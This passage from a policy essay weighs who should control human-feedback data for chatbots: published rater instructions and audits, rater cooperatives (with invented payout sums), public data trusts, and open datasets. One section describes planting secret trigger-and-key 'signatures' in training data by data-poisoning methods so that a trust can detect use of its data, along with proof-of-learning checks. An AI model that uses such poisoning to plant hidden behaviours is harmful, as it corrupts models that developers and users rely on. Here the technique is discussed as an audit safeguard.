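Google and Meta could stop sending work to a vendor they no longer trusted, but they could not take back the information it had already seen. A developer can reduce this risk by hiring its own raters. Interconnects suggests that this would also avoid many of the disputes over publication, though many teams lack the money and time to do it.

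### Remedies that leave ownership alone

Developers could keep their data and still let outsiders check more of it. The simplest step would be publishing the instructions they give raters. Buyers and vendors have to write these anyway, so publishing them should take little extra work. NVIDIA has done it, and OpenAI did it once. A public specification of how a model should behave is only a partial substitute, because it leaves out what the developer told raters to do in awkward cases.

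The harder objection to publishing a developer's instructions is that they need to stay secret. The Next Web argues that rivals can reproduce a dataset more easily than the methods behind it, which would make the instructions among a developer's most valuable assets. A developer could address much of this objection by publishing them some months after a model's release and leaving out passages that would help attackers.

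Documenting the data would reveal less about a developer's methods than releasing the data. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a "datasheet" describing who made it, how they made it, and what they were paid. For human feedback, a datasheet could give the raters' countries and languages, how often they agreed, and what share of their judgements the developer discarded. Developers can fairly object that reconstructing this for old data would be expensive. If a vendor has passed the work through subcontractors, the developer may not know who did the rating, and a duty to document would give it a reason to find out.

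Audits can go further without making anything public. Vendors already accept security inspections. Scale, for example, cites outside testing and recognised certifications. Those checks test whether a company protects its files, but not whether the ratings in them are sound. A data auditor could sample records at random, compare the judgements a developer kept with those it discarded, and refit the reward model with the discarded ones included. The EU's AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they filtered it, and to show this to regulators on request. Regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, which answers part of the secrecy objection.

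Independent researchers could ask questions that an auditor working from a checklist would miss. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data held by the largest online platforms, and a similar rule could cover feedback data. If developers worry that a researcher might later join a competitor, they could let researchers run their analyses on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. Somebody would have to pay for the staff and the privacy checks.

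None of these remedies would let auditors, researchers or raters change the guidelines themselves.

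## The case for ownership by the raters

A vendor normally pays a rater once for a judgement that a developer can use for years. Supporters of rater ownership think raters should keep a share of what their feedback later earns and a vote on how it is used. They took the idea from a debate about unpaid users of search engines and social networks, so it needs some adjusting to fit raters, who are already paid.

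### Why a wage might not settle the matter

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) contrasted two attitudes to data. Companies that treat data as capital see it as a by-product of people's online lives, free to whoever collects it, and the profits reward entrepreneurs. If data is labour, it belongs to the people who generate it, and paying them encourages more and better contributions. The paper also called free data wasteful, because companies coaxed feedback out of whoever happened to be online instead of paying people who knew the subject.

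Developers have since fixed part of that problem by paying experts. Most people would also call a paid rating "labour" more readily than they would a search query. But workers don't automatically own what they make. A carpenter on wages, for example, has no claim on the finished tables. Anyone arguing for ownership by raters has to show that raters are more like television actors, whose unions won residuals, which are extra payments made when a broadcaster repeats a programme.

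One reason to pay raters a royalty is that nobody knows, when a rater delivers a record, what it will be worth. It may help train several generations of a model, or end up among the millions of dollars' worth of feedback that Lambert thinks developers never use. A royalty shares that risk between the rater and the developer, though a rater with rent to pay may sensibly prefer a fixed fee.

A better reason is that some raters are training their own replacements. Mercor paid Katya, the former journalist, for the hours spent on ideal answers. If those answers help a model do journalists' work, Katya could lose income for years, and an hourly fee agreed beforehand is unlikely to cover that. A royalty would help, although journalists who never rated anything wouldn't receive it.

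A single rater cannot negotiate a royalty with OpenAI, so raters would need an organisation to bargain for them. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later proposed "mediators of individual data", which would bargain for many people at once. *Community by Design* (2025) groups these mediators with data unions, data trusts and data cooperatives as means of collective bargaining. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) likens data cooperatives to labour unions. The likeness is only partial, because a cooperative would hold the data its members produce, while a union bargains over pay and the employer keeps the product.

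Divya Siddarth, a political economist then at Microsoft, argues in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that most data was never individual property, since even an email involves its sender, its recipients and everyone copied in. Siddarth concludes that rights over data should be collective, and that a cooperative should manage them as a fiduciary, which must put its client's interests first, as an accountant or financial adviser would. The cooperative would decide who may see, store, use or buy the data, and pass the benefits back as money, services or recognition.

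The argument that data is collective because it concerns several people is a better guide than the labour argument to how people might govern feedback, but it gives weaker support to ownership by raters. On that view, a cooperative made up only of raters leaves out the users who wrote the prompts and everyone the model later answers.

### How a raters' cooperative would work

If 200 nurses who rate a chatbot's medical answers formed a cooperative, they would first decide who can join, perhaps anyone who has completed ten hours of acceptable work. Each member would license their written critiques to the cooperative. Copyright does not protect rankings, so members would also promise not to sell theirs separately. The cooperative would hold the records and let developers use them on agreed terms.

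Keeping the records inside the cooperative would be hard because, as Henderson and Prewitt (2023) note in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, anyone who can see data can find a way to copy it. Individual sellers also drive prices down, since anyone who expects somebody else to sell does better by selling first and for less.

Each member would have one vote, regardless of how many answers they had rated. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a hypothetical law that would give members full control of such bodies through direct or delegated votes. Two hundred nurses could not debate every contract, so they would probably elect a board, vote on general limits such as a ban on sales to insurers, and leave negotiations to staff.

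The licence would set out the limits. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, tried this with three organisations representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision, each preparing a set of 400 photographs for AI developers. The organisations started from standard Creative Commons terms and added clauses on permitted uses, restricted sectors, safeguarding and respectful portrayal. The modular format made the choices easier to handle, but worries remained about how anyone would monitor and enforce the terms. Nurses would have more reason to worry, because a ranking leaves no recognisable trace in a finished model. Their licence would need a right to inspect the developer's training records.

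The cooperative would have to check its members' ratings before selling them, for instance by mixing in questions with known answers. It would need the power to reject ratings and expel careless members, which is awkward for managers those members elect. Outside reviewers could make these decisions instead. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought a data union could gain from certifying quality, and buyers who have received padded batches from ordinary vendors might well pay for that.

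The cooperative would then have to divide the money. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues were working on ways to pay for each data point according to how much it improves a model. This method can badly underpay raters whose judgements overlap. If ten nurses all spot the same dangerous dose, removing any one of their judgements changes the model very little, so each nurse would earn almost nothing, even if the ten together prevented a serious error. Paying by hours of accepted work is cruder but probably fairer.

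Members who left could keep earning from the records they had already contributed. Licences already sold would have to stay in force, since few developers would pay for data that might be withdrawn during training. Noema also treats leaving as a way to influence the organisation, because unhappy members can take their data to another cooperative, though this works only if another one exists.

### What one dataset could pay

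The figures in this example are invented. A vendor sells the nurses' dataset to one developer for $500,000 and passes on 60%, so the 200 nurses share $300,000, or $1,500 each. A cooperative instead sells three non-exclusive licences at $200,000 each and spends 20% of its income on costs. That leaves $480,000, or $2,400 per nurse.

Each nurse is $900 better off, but only $400 of that comes from selling the data more than once. The other $500 comes from the cooperative keeping 20% for costs, where the vendor kept 40%. With those lower costs, the cooperative could have paid each nurse $2,000 from the exclusive sale alone. The gain from replacing a real vendor may be smaller, since Mercor, for example, keeps only about a third of its revenue.

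If only one buyer takes a licence, each nurse gets $800, little more than half of what the vendor would have paid. Even $800 is optimistic, because a cooperative pays for recruitment, checking and lawyers before it sells anything. In the last column below, costs stay at $120,000, the amount the cooperative would spend with three buyers.

| Cooperative's sales | Income | Pay per nurse, costs at 20% of income | Pay per nurse, costs fixed at $120,000 |
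|---|---|---|---|
| One exclusive sale | $500,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Three licences | $600,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Two licences | $400,000 | $1,600 | $1,400 |
| One licence | $200,000 | $800 | $400 |

With fixed costs, licensing beats the vendor's $1,500 only if all three buyers buy a license. If the realistic outcomes were three buyers or one, the nurses would need at least a 55% chance of three to match the vendor on average, and they would carry much more risk.

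Developers prefer on-policy feedback, which rates outputs from the model they are training, so the nurses' comparisons would also be hard to sell three times. The nurses' written criteria for a safe answer should be easier to license repeatedly. A cautious cooperative could charge a normal fee for the work and a smaller royalty on each later sale, so that members did not depend on sales that might never happen.

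### Why a group has more power than one rater

People who sell information individually are in a weak position. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the profit goes to whoever can gather information in bulk and control access to it.

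Sellers also unintentionally lower the price of one another's data. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) shows that one person's data is informative about similar people, which makes large datasets easier to acquire. Once 199 nurses have sold their judgements, a developer can predict the 200th nurse's judgements fairly well and has little reason to pay for them.

A shortage of competing buyers makes this worse. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The elasticity of labour supply was well below one, meaning that someone who cut pay by 10% would lose much less than 10% of the work. In the textbook model, a buyer facing an elasticity of e pays a worker this share of what the work is worth to the buyer:

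e / (1 + e)

If the elasticity of labor supply to an employer is 0.5, the worker gets a third of the value their work adds. Nurses have other ways to earn a living, so a developer probably couldn't push their pay that low.

Raters acting as a group can threaten to withhold feedback that the developer would miss. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines "data leverage" as the power people gain because technologies depend on their data. They can withhold the data in a data strike, corrupt it, or give it to a competitor. Raters who corrupted medical feedback would break their contracts and might hurt patients, but a cooperative could use its leverage legitimately by licensing its data to a rival developer.

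The best-known numbers on data strikes come from a simulation of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) removed the strikers' data and measured how well a system trained on the rest performed. A moderately sized strike reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999. Part of that drop occurred because the strikers no longer received personalised suggestions. A raters' strike would not have that effect, so the result probably overstates what raters could do.

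Raters would also lose more by striking than film fans, who can withhold data and still watch films. A rater who stops work loses pay, and the developer normally keeps all the earlier ratings. But a stoppage mid-contract would disrupt the developer's schedule and could be expensive for it too.

Numbers alone give raters little power, because each extra rating adds less information than the one before. A small group that is hard to replace can have more leverage than a large group that is easy to replace. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen raters compare two answers and 70% prefer answer A. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted that percentage, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If half of the raters strike, it rises to about 2.0 points, which a developer would barely notice. But if the strikers are the only raters who understand children's doses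 of medicine, the developer has no reliable judgements on that subject.

Competition law could stop raters from using this leverage. Independent contractors who agree on a price may look like a cartel, and many raters are contractors. Vincent and colleagues want American regulators, and their counterparts elsewhere, to create "safe harbours" that would protect joint bargaining by people who produce information. American farm cooperatives already have special treatment under competition law, according to Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*

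### What existing organisations have paid

Karya, a nonprofit founded in Bengaluru in 2021, is the closest thing to a large working example of rater ownership. It sells data to technology companies at market rates and directs the money left after costs to poor people in rural India. TIME reported that Karya pays workers at least $5 an hour and gives them "de-facto ownership" of the data they make, so they receive the proceeds whenever Karya resells it. Karya isn't a cooperative, so it tests whether workers can keep a share of the income, but not whether they can run the organisation.

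The wages have mattered a great deal to some workers. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Swarnalata Nayak, an artisan in Odisha, earned 4,000 rupees (about $44) in one week by recording speech in Odia. Before that, Nayak sometimes earned only 1,000 rupees a month. More advanced language work pays $10 an hour, and some technical tasks pay up to $25.

Average earnings are much lower. Karya had signed up 134,565 workers by January 2026 and says it has paid $3.2 million in direct wages. That is about $24 each, less than five hours' work at the minimum rate. Many workers may have joined recently or done very little, so the figure is a better measure of how thinly Karya spreads the work than of how well it pays.

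Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes royalties as thin and says that commercial buyers prefer to purchase data outright rather than track continuing claims to it. Those claims also get harder to track once a developer has mixed the data with other material and trained a model on it. This is discouraging for raters, because feedback loses its value sooner than speech recordings do and ought to be harder to resell.

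Data cooperatives have mostly stayed small. In 2021 Siddarth cited Driver's Seat, whose ride-hailing drivers shared a dataset, as one sign that cooperative structures were succeeding "in small ways". The Good Data, a British cooperative that has since dissolved, sold its members' browsing data and put the proceeds towards charitable lending and its own development. By 2023 Henderson and Prewitt, who support the idea, conceded that data coalitions had struggled to gain momentum without legal support.

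The Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023, has a sturdier business model. American credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, pool anonymised records and charge approved companies for access. Nicole and colleagues describe how the fees cover running costs and the participating credit unions share the rest. But the exchange's members are institutions with their own staff and budgets. The customers whose transactions fill the database benefit only indirectly, if their credit union uses the money or the analysis to serve them better.

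### Replacement, capital and mandate

Developers can often replace raters who ask for more by hiring in another country or using AI feedback for the simpler judgements. Specialists are harder to replace, but they tend to earn the most already, so cooperatives might help the lowest-paid raters least. Even Karya's workers, who make scarce recordings in Odia, might be replaceable, because tens of millions of people speak the language. A buyer could approach other speakers unless a cooperative had organised a large share of them.

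Cooperatives also need money before they have anything to sell. If the invented cooperative paid each nurse the vendor's $1,500 in advance, it would need $300,000 for wages on top of its $120,000 in costs. With only one licence sold, it would be $220,000 short. By contrast, Mercor raised $750 million in one month. Karya received $1 million from Google's charitable arm in 2024, according to DRK Foundation, which lists Google among Karya's clients. The grant was for training in AI skills, but it equals almost a third of all the wages Karya has paid.

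Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues themselves doubted that a small player could succeed without a large technology company as a partner. That partner would probably also be a buyer, which would make it awkward for raters to bargain hard. Public loans are more promising. In the 1930s, federal loans helped rural Americans set up electricity cooperatives, and member-owned utilities now supply more than 42 million people. But a lender would want evidence of steady buyers, and demand for feedback is much less predictable than demand for electricity.

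Money cannot solve the objection about values, which is that several thousand raters have no obvious right to set the values of a chatbot with a billion users. Vendors choose raters for their skills, availability and price, and nobody elects them. A cooperative could be democratic for its members and still give the chatbot's users no say.

This weakens the raters' claim to govern, but not their claim to income. Raters can deserve a royalty because their work keeps earning money, just as actors receive residuals without any right to re-edit the film. They also have a good claim to vote on matters that mainly affect them, such as how much disturbing material they must read, who learns their names, and whether a buyer may use their work to build a system that monitors or replaces them. They have a weaker claim to vote on how a model should answer a question about eating beef, because that mainly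 affects other people.

The two claims are harder to separate when a cooperative becomes powerful. Nurses who refuse to rate answers for an insurer are using a freedom any worker should have. But if one cooperative represented nearly every nurse a developer could hire, and used that position to decide what chatbots tell patients about abortion, patients could reasonably object that they never chose those nurses to decide for them.

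## The case for a public trust

Supporters of a public trust argue that if feedback data helps to decide how a model treats the public, whoever controls the data should have a legal duty to the public. Their argument starts with the people a chatbot affects. A patient who objects to what a nurses' cooperative has taught a chatbot about abortion is still affected by its answers, but cannot join the cooperative and had no say in its contracts. The answers can also affect people who never use the chatbot, such as a pupil whose teacher plans lessons with it or a cattle farmer whose customers ask it about eating beef.

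Being affected by something justifies a share in running it only if the effects are serious and hard to avoid. People who live next to a bakery can complain about the noise, but they don't get a vote on the recipes. Chatbots meet this condition better than bakeries do. A user who dislikes one chatbot's views can switch to another, but a pupil cannot choose the software a teacher uses, and a farmer cannot choose the software customers use.

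### A national trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) works out how such a trust might operate. It starts from the premises that AI depends on the "digital commons" (the writing, art, science and software that people have put online) and that a few companies build the leading models, while the people who supplied this material have almost no say.

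The next premise is that these companies harm others without compensating them. Cheap machine-written text makes good information harder to find. When a chatbot answers a programming question, a site like Stack Exchange loses a visit and the advertising income that comes with it. Artists lose commissions to image generators trained on their work. Chan and colleagues add that no existing arrangement corrects this imbalance. They conclude that a public body could correct it by controlling access to the data, since developers cannot train without it.

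The first premise doesn't fit paid ratings well, because OpenAI commissioned the ranking of the beef answers rather than taking it from a commons. The premise about harm to others fits feedback better. Programmers who write examples for coding models may be helping to replace programmers, just as Katya may be helping to replace journalists.

The claim that nothing else would work is the easiest to dispute. A tax could fund grants to artists and a regulator could order audits, and neither requires holding any data. Chan and colleagues prefer royalties to a windfall tax because royalties could start immediately, whereas a windfall tax would not take effect until AI had transformed the economy. But an ordinary tax on AI revenue could also start immediately. A trust adds the power to refuse access to the data and set conditions.

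The trust would be national, in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. It would collect web text itself. For human feedback, vendors and crowdwork platforms would choose, or be required by the government, to let raters place their ratings in the trust. Chan and colleagues expect raters to accept, since pooling would strengthen their bargaining position, but they expect some platforms to resist unless the requirement also covers their competitors. The trust would also hold the feedback that users give to chatbots.

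Commercial developers would license the data for a share of their revenue. The money would go into funds for people who contribute to the commons, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs goes to artists. Licences could also require audits or limit how quickly customers can generate text. Trustees would represent a range of views and report to the legislature, but Chan and colleagues leave other governance decisions to whoever sets up the trust. That is a large omission for feedback data, because the choice of trustees could affect what models learn about contested subjects.

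Chan and colleagues want the trust to publish data that makes models safer, including ratings that teach them to avoid harm, without the usual conditions. This exception could cover much of the feedback. Everyone benefits from a safer model whether or not they paid for it, so companies have a reason to wait for somebody else to fund the work. That is a good argument for public money, but the exception would also leave the trust unable to set terms for some of the ratings that matter most to a model's values.

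### Checking what a developer trained on

The trust would have little bargaining power if developers could take its data and secretly add their own. Chan and colleagues therefore propose three technical checks on developers that have agreed to train only on the trust's data.

The trust would hide signatures in its data to confirm that a developer used it. A signature pairs an unusual input with a secret key. The trust alters the data so that a model trained on it tends to produce the key when given the input. The method comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants records to make a model misbehave. In earlier research, altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen image.

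Suppose the trust plants 20 signatures, and a model that never saw the data has a 1% chance of producing each key. If those chances are independent, such a model would produce three or more keys only about once in a thousand tests. Three matches would then be good evidence that the developer used the data.

The signatures must be hard to find, must work even if the model sees the data only once, and must not make the model noticeably worse. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method can meet all three requirements. A developer could also train on the trust's data alongside its own, or use training techniques that weaken the effect of planted records but somewhat reduce the model's performance.

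Chan and colleagues do not work out a signature for human feedback and only cite research on poisoning reinforcement learning. Designing one would be harder for small datasets. In NVIDIA's collection of 40,476 comparisons, 0.01% is four records. A trust might have to plant many more, and a developer's staff could spot strange preferences by reading through the file.

To check whether the developer used other data, the trust uses proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues devised. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and records the data and settings needed to repeat the training between saves. The trust tests whether the initial weights look random, since a model that had already been trained on private data would not start from random numbers. It then takes a saved version, Wi, repeats the next stretch of training,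 and compares the result with the developer's next saved version, Wi+1. It rejects the proof if the two differ by more than the small amount that differences between computer chips could cause.

Repeating every stretch of training would take about as much computation as training the model again, so the trust would check a sample. If a developer had used private data in 10 of 1,000 stretches and the trust repeated 50 at random, it would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 10. Jia and colleagues suggest checking the stretches that changed the weights most. As of 2023, no method of choosing stretches had a formal guarantee against cheating. Developers might also refuse to share their weights, so the trust would have to check in secret or hire outsiders under strict confidentiality rules.

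RLHF starts from a model that has already been trained extensively, so the test for random initial weights would fail even for an honest developer. The trust would have to check the model's whole training history or accept that private feedback might have shaped the model earlier.

Finally, the trust would check that the public is using the model it inspected. It could compute a hash of the final weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and give it to the cloud company that runs the model. The cloud company would refuse to run weights with a different hash and would alert the trust. This depends on the cloud company being independent of the developer, but Google, for example, is both a cloud company and a developer.

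If a developer has its own computers, the trust could put secret, unusual questions to both the public model and the trust's copy of the weights, then compare the probabilities they assign to possible next words. Some developers add noise to these probabilities to stop rivals copying a model, and they would have to explain it to the trust. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little without a copy of the weights. The check is also a recurring expense, because a chatbot that its developer adjusts every week in response to users' ratings would need a new inspection every week.

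None of this gives a developer a reason to join. Chan and colleagues suggest a law requiring developers to get the trust's permission before training commercial models on web data, or a label like Fair Trade for companies that join voluntarily. They also think the trust could attract developers by cleaning data for them and reducing their legal risk. They admit they do not know whether enough customers would pay extra for the label. A law looks necessary, at least for the largest developers, which can afford to collect their own data.

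### Trusts that people choose

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence had proposed a less centralised kind of trust four years earlier, in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. People would pool their data rights in trusts of their own choosing and could switch if they became dissatisfied. One trust might share data freely for medical research, another might seek the highest price, and a third might take as few risks as possible. Some could consult their members constantly, like a cooperative, while others could leave most decisions to the trustees.

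Trustees would owe their members undivided loyalty. They could receive a salary but could not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sued, the trustees would have to show they had acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence use this standard of loyalty to reject a rival proposal, under which companies that collect data would owe a duty of loyalty to users. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not act as trustee for its own raters, because it also has to make money for its shareholders.

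This plan can work even though data is not property. A report commissioned by the Open Data Institute concluded that data cannot be held in trust because nobody can own it. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that people already put bank balances in trust, though a balance is only a right to payment from a bank. A rater could likewise put the right to a copy of their ratings in trust.

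But the available rights are narrow. In 2019 people could not hand their GDPR rights of access, erasure and portability (the right to move data to another service) to a trustee, so Delacroix and Lawrence wanted the law changed. Portability covers only data that a person provided, and only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract. It probably covers a rating given under a contract but not a vendor's score for the rater's reliability. Organisations also have a month to answer an access request, while Delacroix and Lawrence imagined trusts getting the data within milliseconds.

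A choice of trusts would help raters who want different things, but it does less for the patient, the pupil and the farmer. Trustees owe their loyalty to members, and these people would not be members because they have no ratings to contribute. Developers could also license data from whichever trust scrutinized them least. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the law should limit what all trusts may do, and might even require them to share some health data for the public good. Outsiders would then rely mainly on the legislature for protection.

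### What happened in Europe

The EU has tried something similar for data in general. Its Data Governance Act has applied since 24 September 2023, according to EU Reporter's *European strategy for data* (2023). The act regulates data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with others that want it. They can charge for this service but cannot use the data for their own purposes. The act also lets non-profit groups register as "data altruism" organisations, which collect donated data for causes such as medical research, and donors can withdraw their consent.

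In July 2026 the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es, described three of the registered organisations. Beyond the Scope checks documents such as tax and employment records for lenders. Weber Economía y Salud runs a platform for sharing health and economic data. DATALOG, an altruism organisation in Barcelona, collects data about city life and lets approved users analyse it on a secure server without taking it away. The three organisations' work has little to do with rating AI answers, but DATALOG's server would suit feedback data well.

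Few organisations seem to have wanted the altruism label. The European Commission dropped a planned rulebook for altruism organisations because of low uptake, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, the Council's presidency wrote that an evaluation had found the rules for intermediaries "overly stringent" for them to find a sustainable financial model. A trust that hopes to fund itself through fees could face the same problem, because the neutrality rules that make an intermediary trustworthy also stop it from earning money in the ways that ordinary data companies do.

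The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the act and move a simpler version of its rules into the Data Act. Under the May draft, intermediaries would no longer have to register, and they could offer other services without setting up a separate company. Governments could fund intermediaries and altruism organisations that are legally separate from them, which might help a feedback trust more than the other changes.

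EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes much of this. In *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, it warned that voluntary registration could make the trust label mean little. In a later position paper, EDRi (2026) argued that the whole package shifts power towards companies that hold data. These changes are in the same package as the proposed GDPR amendments, so they also await a deal between member states and the European Parliament. Until then, the 2023 regime applies.

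### Who would control the trustees

Developers would have strong reasons to influence a trust that controlled their data. Chan and colleagues expect them to lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off people who hold data. The researchers propose that the board disclose its funding, that members follow strict rules on conflicts of interest, and that civil society groups review the board's decisions.

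The trust might find government pressure harder to resist. Chan and colleagues imagine trustees giving a government data to build a model for its intelligence services, despite seeing the privacy risk, and a government forcing the trust to remove embarrassing facts from the data. They want the trust to be as independent as a central bank and to keep part of its royalties so that ministers cannot threaten its budget.

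The comparison with central banks is less reassuring for feedback data than for web text. Outsiders can see when many central banks miss their inflation targets, but they have no comparable number for judging whether a chatbot has answered a question about abortion well. A government could influence the answer without deleting any data, by pressing the trustees to change the instructions for raters or to recruit more raters from regions that support the government. Publishing the instructions and the make-up of the rating panel would make this easier to detect. The trust would also hold a record of what thousands of people think about politics and religion, so it should keep their names somewhere the government cannot easily reach.

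Royalties would reduce the trust's dependence on ministers but increase its dependence on developers. Suppose a trust costs $50 million a year and gets $30 million of that from one company. Trustees who refused that company a licence would lose 60% of their budget. A statutory levy on every developer would be safer than royalties the trust negotiates with each one, provided the legislature could not easily cut the levy.

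Several trusts would be harder to capture than one. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) argues that a single authority makes capture more damaging and hides it, because the authority judges its own conduct. Dispersing control limits the damage and makes capture easier to detect, though it does not prevent it. The paper also describes "structural capture", in which a dominant supplier gets its way by threatening to withdraw. A feedback trust would be exposed to this even with an honest board, because it depends on vendors to find raters and on developers to supply new model answers.

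However, having several trusts conflicts with Chan and colleagues' plan, under which developers may train only on the trust's data. That rule gives the trust most of its bargaining power, and it is also why a captured trust would be so dangerous. If developers could choose among ten trusts, a captured one would do less harm, but each would have less power to demand royalties or audits. Minimum legal terms for every licence could restore some of that power.

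The same rule causes trouble across borders, because an American trust and a British trust cannot both insist that a model use only their own data. They would have to accept each other's. A developer might also move its training to a country with no trust. The law could discourage this by applying to any model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, as the EU's AI Act does. A large market could probably enforce such a law, since developers would not want to lose its customers. A small country would have less leverage, and its trustees would still need access to weights and training records held abroad.

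### A trust for feedback alone

A trust that left out web text would avoid some of the worst practical problems, because it would not have to copy much of the internet or deal with millions of copyright holders. Vendors already keep records of who rated what. Repeating part of a model's fine-tuning, the later training that includes RLHF, should also cost much less than repeating part of its original training.

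But a trust for feedback data would have much less power over developers. Any developer it refused could hire raters to produce similar rankings, which nobody owns. Its comparisons would also lose value as models changed. Chan and colleagues already wanted to set up their trust early, before AI feedback weakened its position. To make developers depend on the trust, a law would have to stop them from buying ratings themselves. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in its chatbot would then need the trustees' help to collect the data to fix it.

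A more modest trust would let developers buy feedback but require them to deposit a copy, along with the instructions and the judgements they discarded. Trustees could check the deposits without hidden signatures by comparing them with the vendors' delivery records. If a vendor had delivered 40,000 comparisons and the developer had deposited 31,000, the trustees could ask about the other 9,000. This check would probably miss ratings by the developer's own staff. Approved researchers could study the deposits on a secure server like DATALOG's. UK Biobank, which manages volunteers' health data for approved scientists, offers some precedent, although in 2023 Chan and colleagues knew of no attempt to set up a data trust for training AI.

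A deposit would let outsiders see the data but not influence what developers collect. To give them that influence, the trust could commission its own ratings. At the price of Lambert's smaller contract, $10 million would buy 20 batches, before staff costs. The trust could choose raters at random, so that patients and cattle farmers had a chance of taking part, and publish the instructions it gave them.

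Developers might ignore the trust's ratings, so a law could require them to test each new model against the ratings and publish the score. The trust would have to keep some ratings secret, as Chan and colleagues suggest for important safety tests, so that developers couldn't train on them. The farmer could then find out how far a chatbot's answers about beef differ from the panel's views, but the developer would still decide whether to change the chatbot.

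## The case for open datasets

Supporters of open datasets want human feedback data published so that nobody has to rely on the honesty of a developer or a trustee. A farmer who suspected a chatbot of promoting veganism could ask any competent researcher to look through the ratings, and the developer would have no say in the choice.

Publishing a dataset also lets outsiders find and fix its mistakes. In 2022 the developer Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in which raters had judged answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Binghai Wang and colleagues later trained ten reward models on this data (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024). For about a quarter of the comparisons, the models on average favoured the answer the rater had rejected. Some of these were probably errors and others close calls. The team published its measurements, so anyone using the data can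 relabel or drop the doubtful comparisons.

People who can't afford a data vendor can train their own models on open data. In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington trained a chatbot called Guanaco on fewer than 10,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset written and ranked by volunteers. The largest version took a day to train on one graphics processor and came close to the ChatGPT of the time in tests judged by GPT-4.

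These examples support the case for publishing data, but they don't show what data the leading chatbots were trained on. A developer can publish one dataset and train its product on another. The farmer would learn whose judgements shaped the chatbot only if its developer released the ratings used to train it and the instructions the raters followed.

### Open access and a governed commons

The word "commons" has a narrower meaning in economics than in discussions of data, where people often use it for any free dataset. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders sharing a pasture would ruin it, because each keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules, some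 of which had lasted for centuries.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that a dataset is comparable to a shared pasture because the labour of looking after it can run out, even though copying the data doesn't use it up. Somebody has to remove bad records, keep track of where the rest came from and defend the licence. In a commons, a defined community makes the rules for this work and for who may use the result. A dataset can be open for anyone to download without having such a community or giving people a vote on the rules.

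Ostrom found eight features that long-lived commons tend to share. The table applies them to an invented commons of chatbot ratings.

| Ostrom's principle | A possible rule for shared ratings |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Anyone who has rated 50 answers can join; the commons holds ratings and notes, but not names |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match use with contribution | Companies that train on the ratings supply new ones or pay towards upkeep |
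| A say for the people affected | Members vote on the rating instructions |
| Monitoring | Auditors chosen by members check random samples |
| Graduated sanctions | A careless rater gets a warning, then a suspension, then expulsion |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | A panel decides contested deletions within three days |
| Recognition by outside authorities | The law lets the group hold data and sign licences |
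| Nested layers | Each language group writes its own guidance within the shared rules |

Garrido-Merchán uses these principles to classify collective AI projects by what they share (data, computing power, models, evaluation or energy). The taxonomy rates open datasets strong on boundaries, contribution and nesting, using Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers, as its example. It does not list a say for the people affected among their strengths. Graduated sanctions are weak in almost all the projects, because most can only exclude people who misbehave. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they fit the best-known feedback datasets well. OpenAssistant came closest to a commons, since its volunteers moderated one another and could propose changes to the guidelines.

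There is little evidence on how such rules would work for feedback, and the nearest trial dealt with prompts. For *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025), members of community groups in Montréal wrote 443 prompts about streets and parks. A language model answering contested planning questions recommended a compromise 24% of the time when given a prompt by one opinionated author, and 48% to 52% of the time when given prompts from the commons. That range covers three sets of rules: anyone could contribute freely, maintainers applied quotas for each group, or organisations could also veto harmful outputs. The number of authors seems to have mattered more than the rules.

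The rules may have made people happier with the answers. Reviewers' average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7 with quotas alone and 5.5 when the veto was added. Mushkani reports that the veto cut the time to deal with harmful outputs from about 30 hours to under 6, but those figures come from a synthetic log of incidents.

### The main public releases

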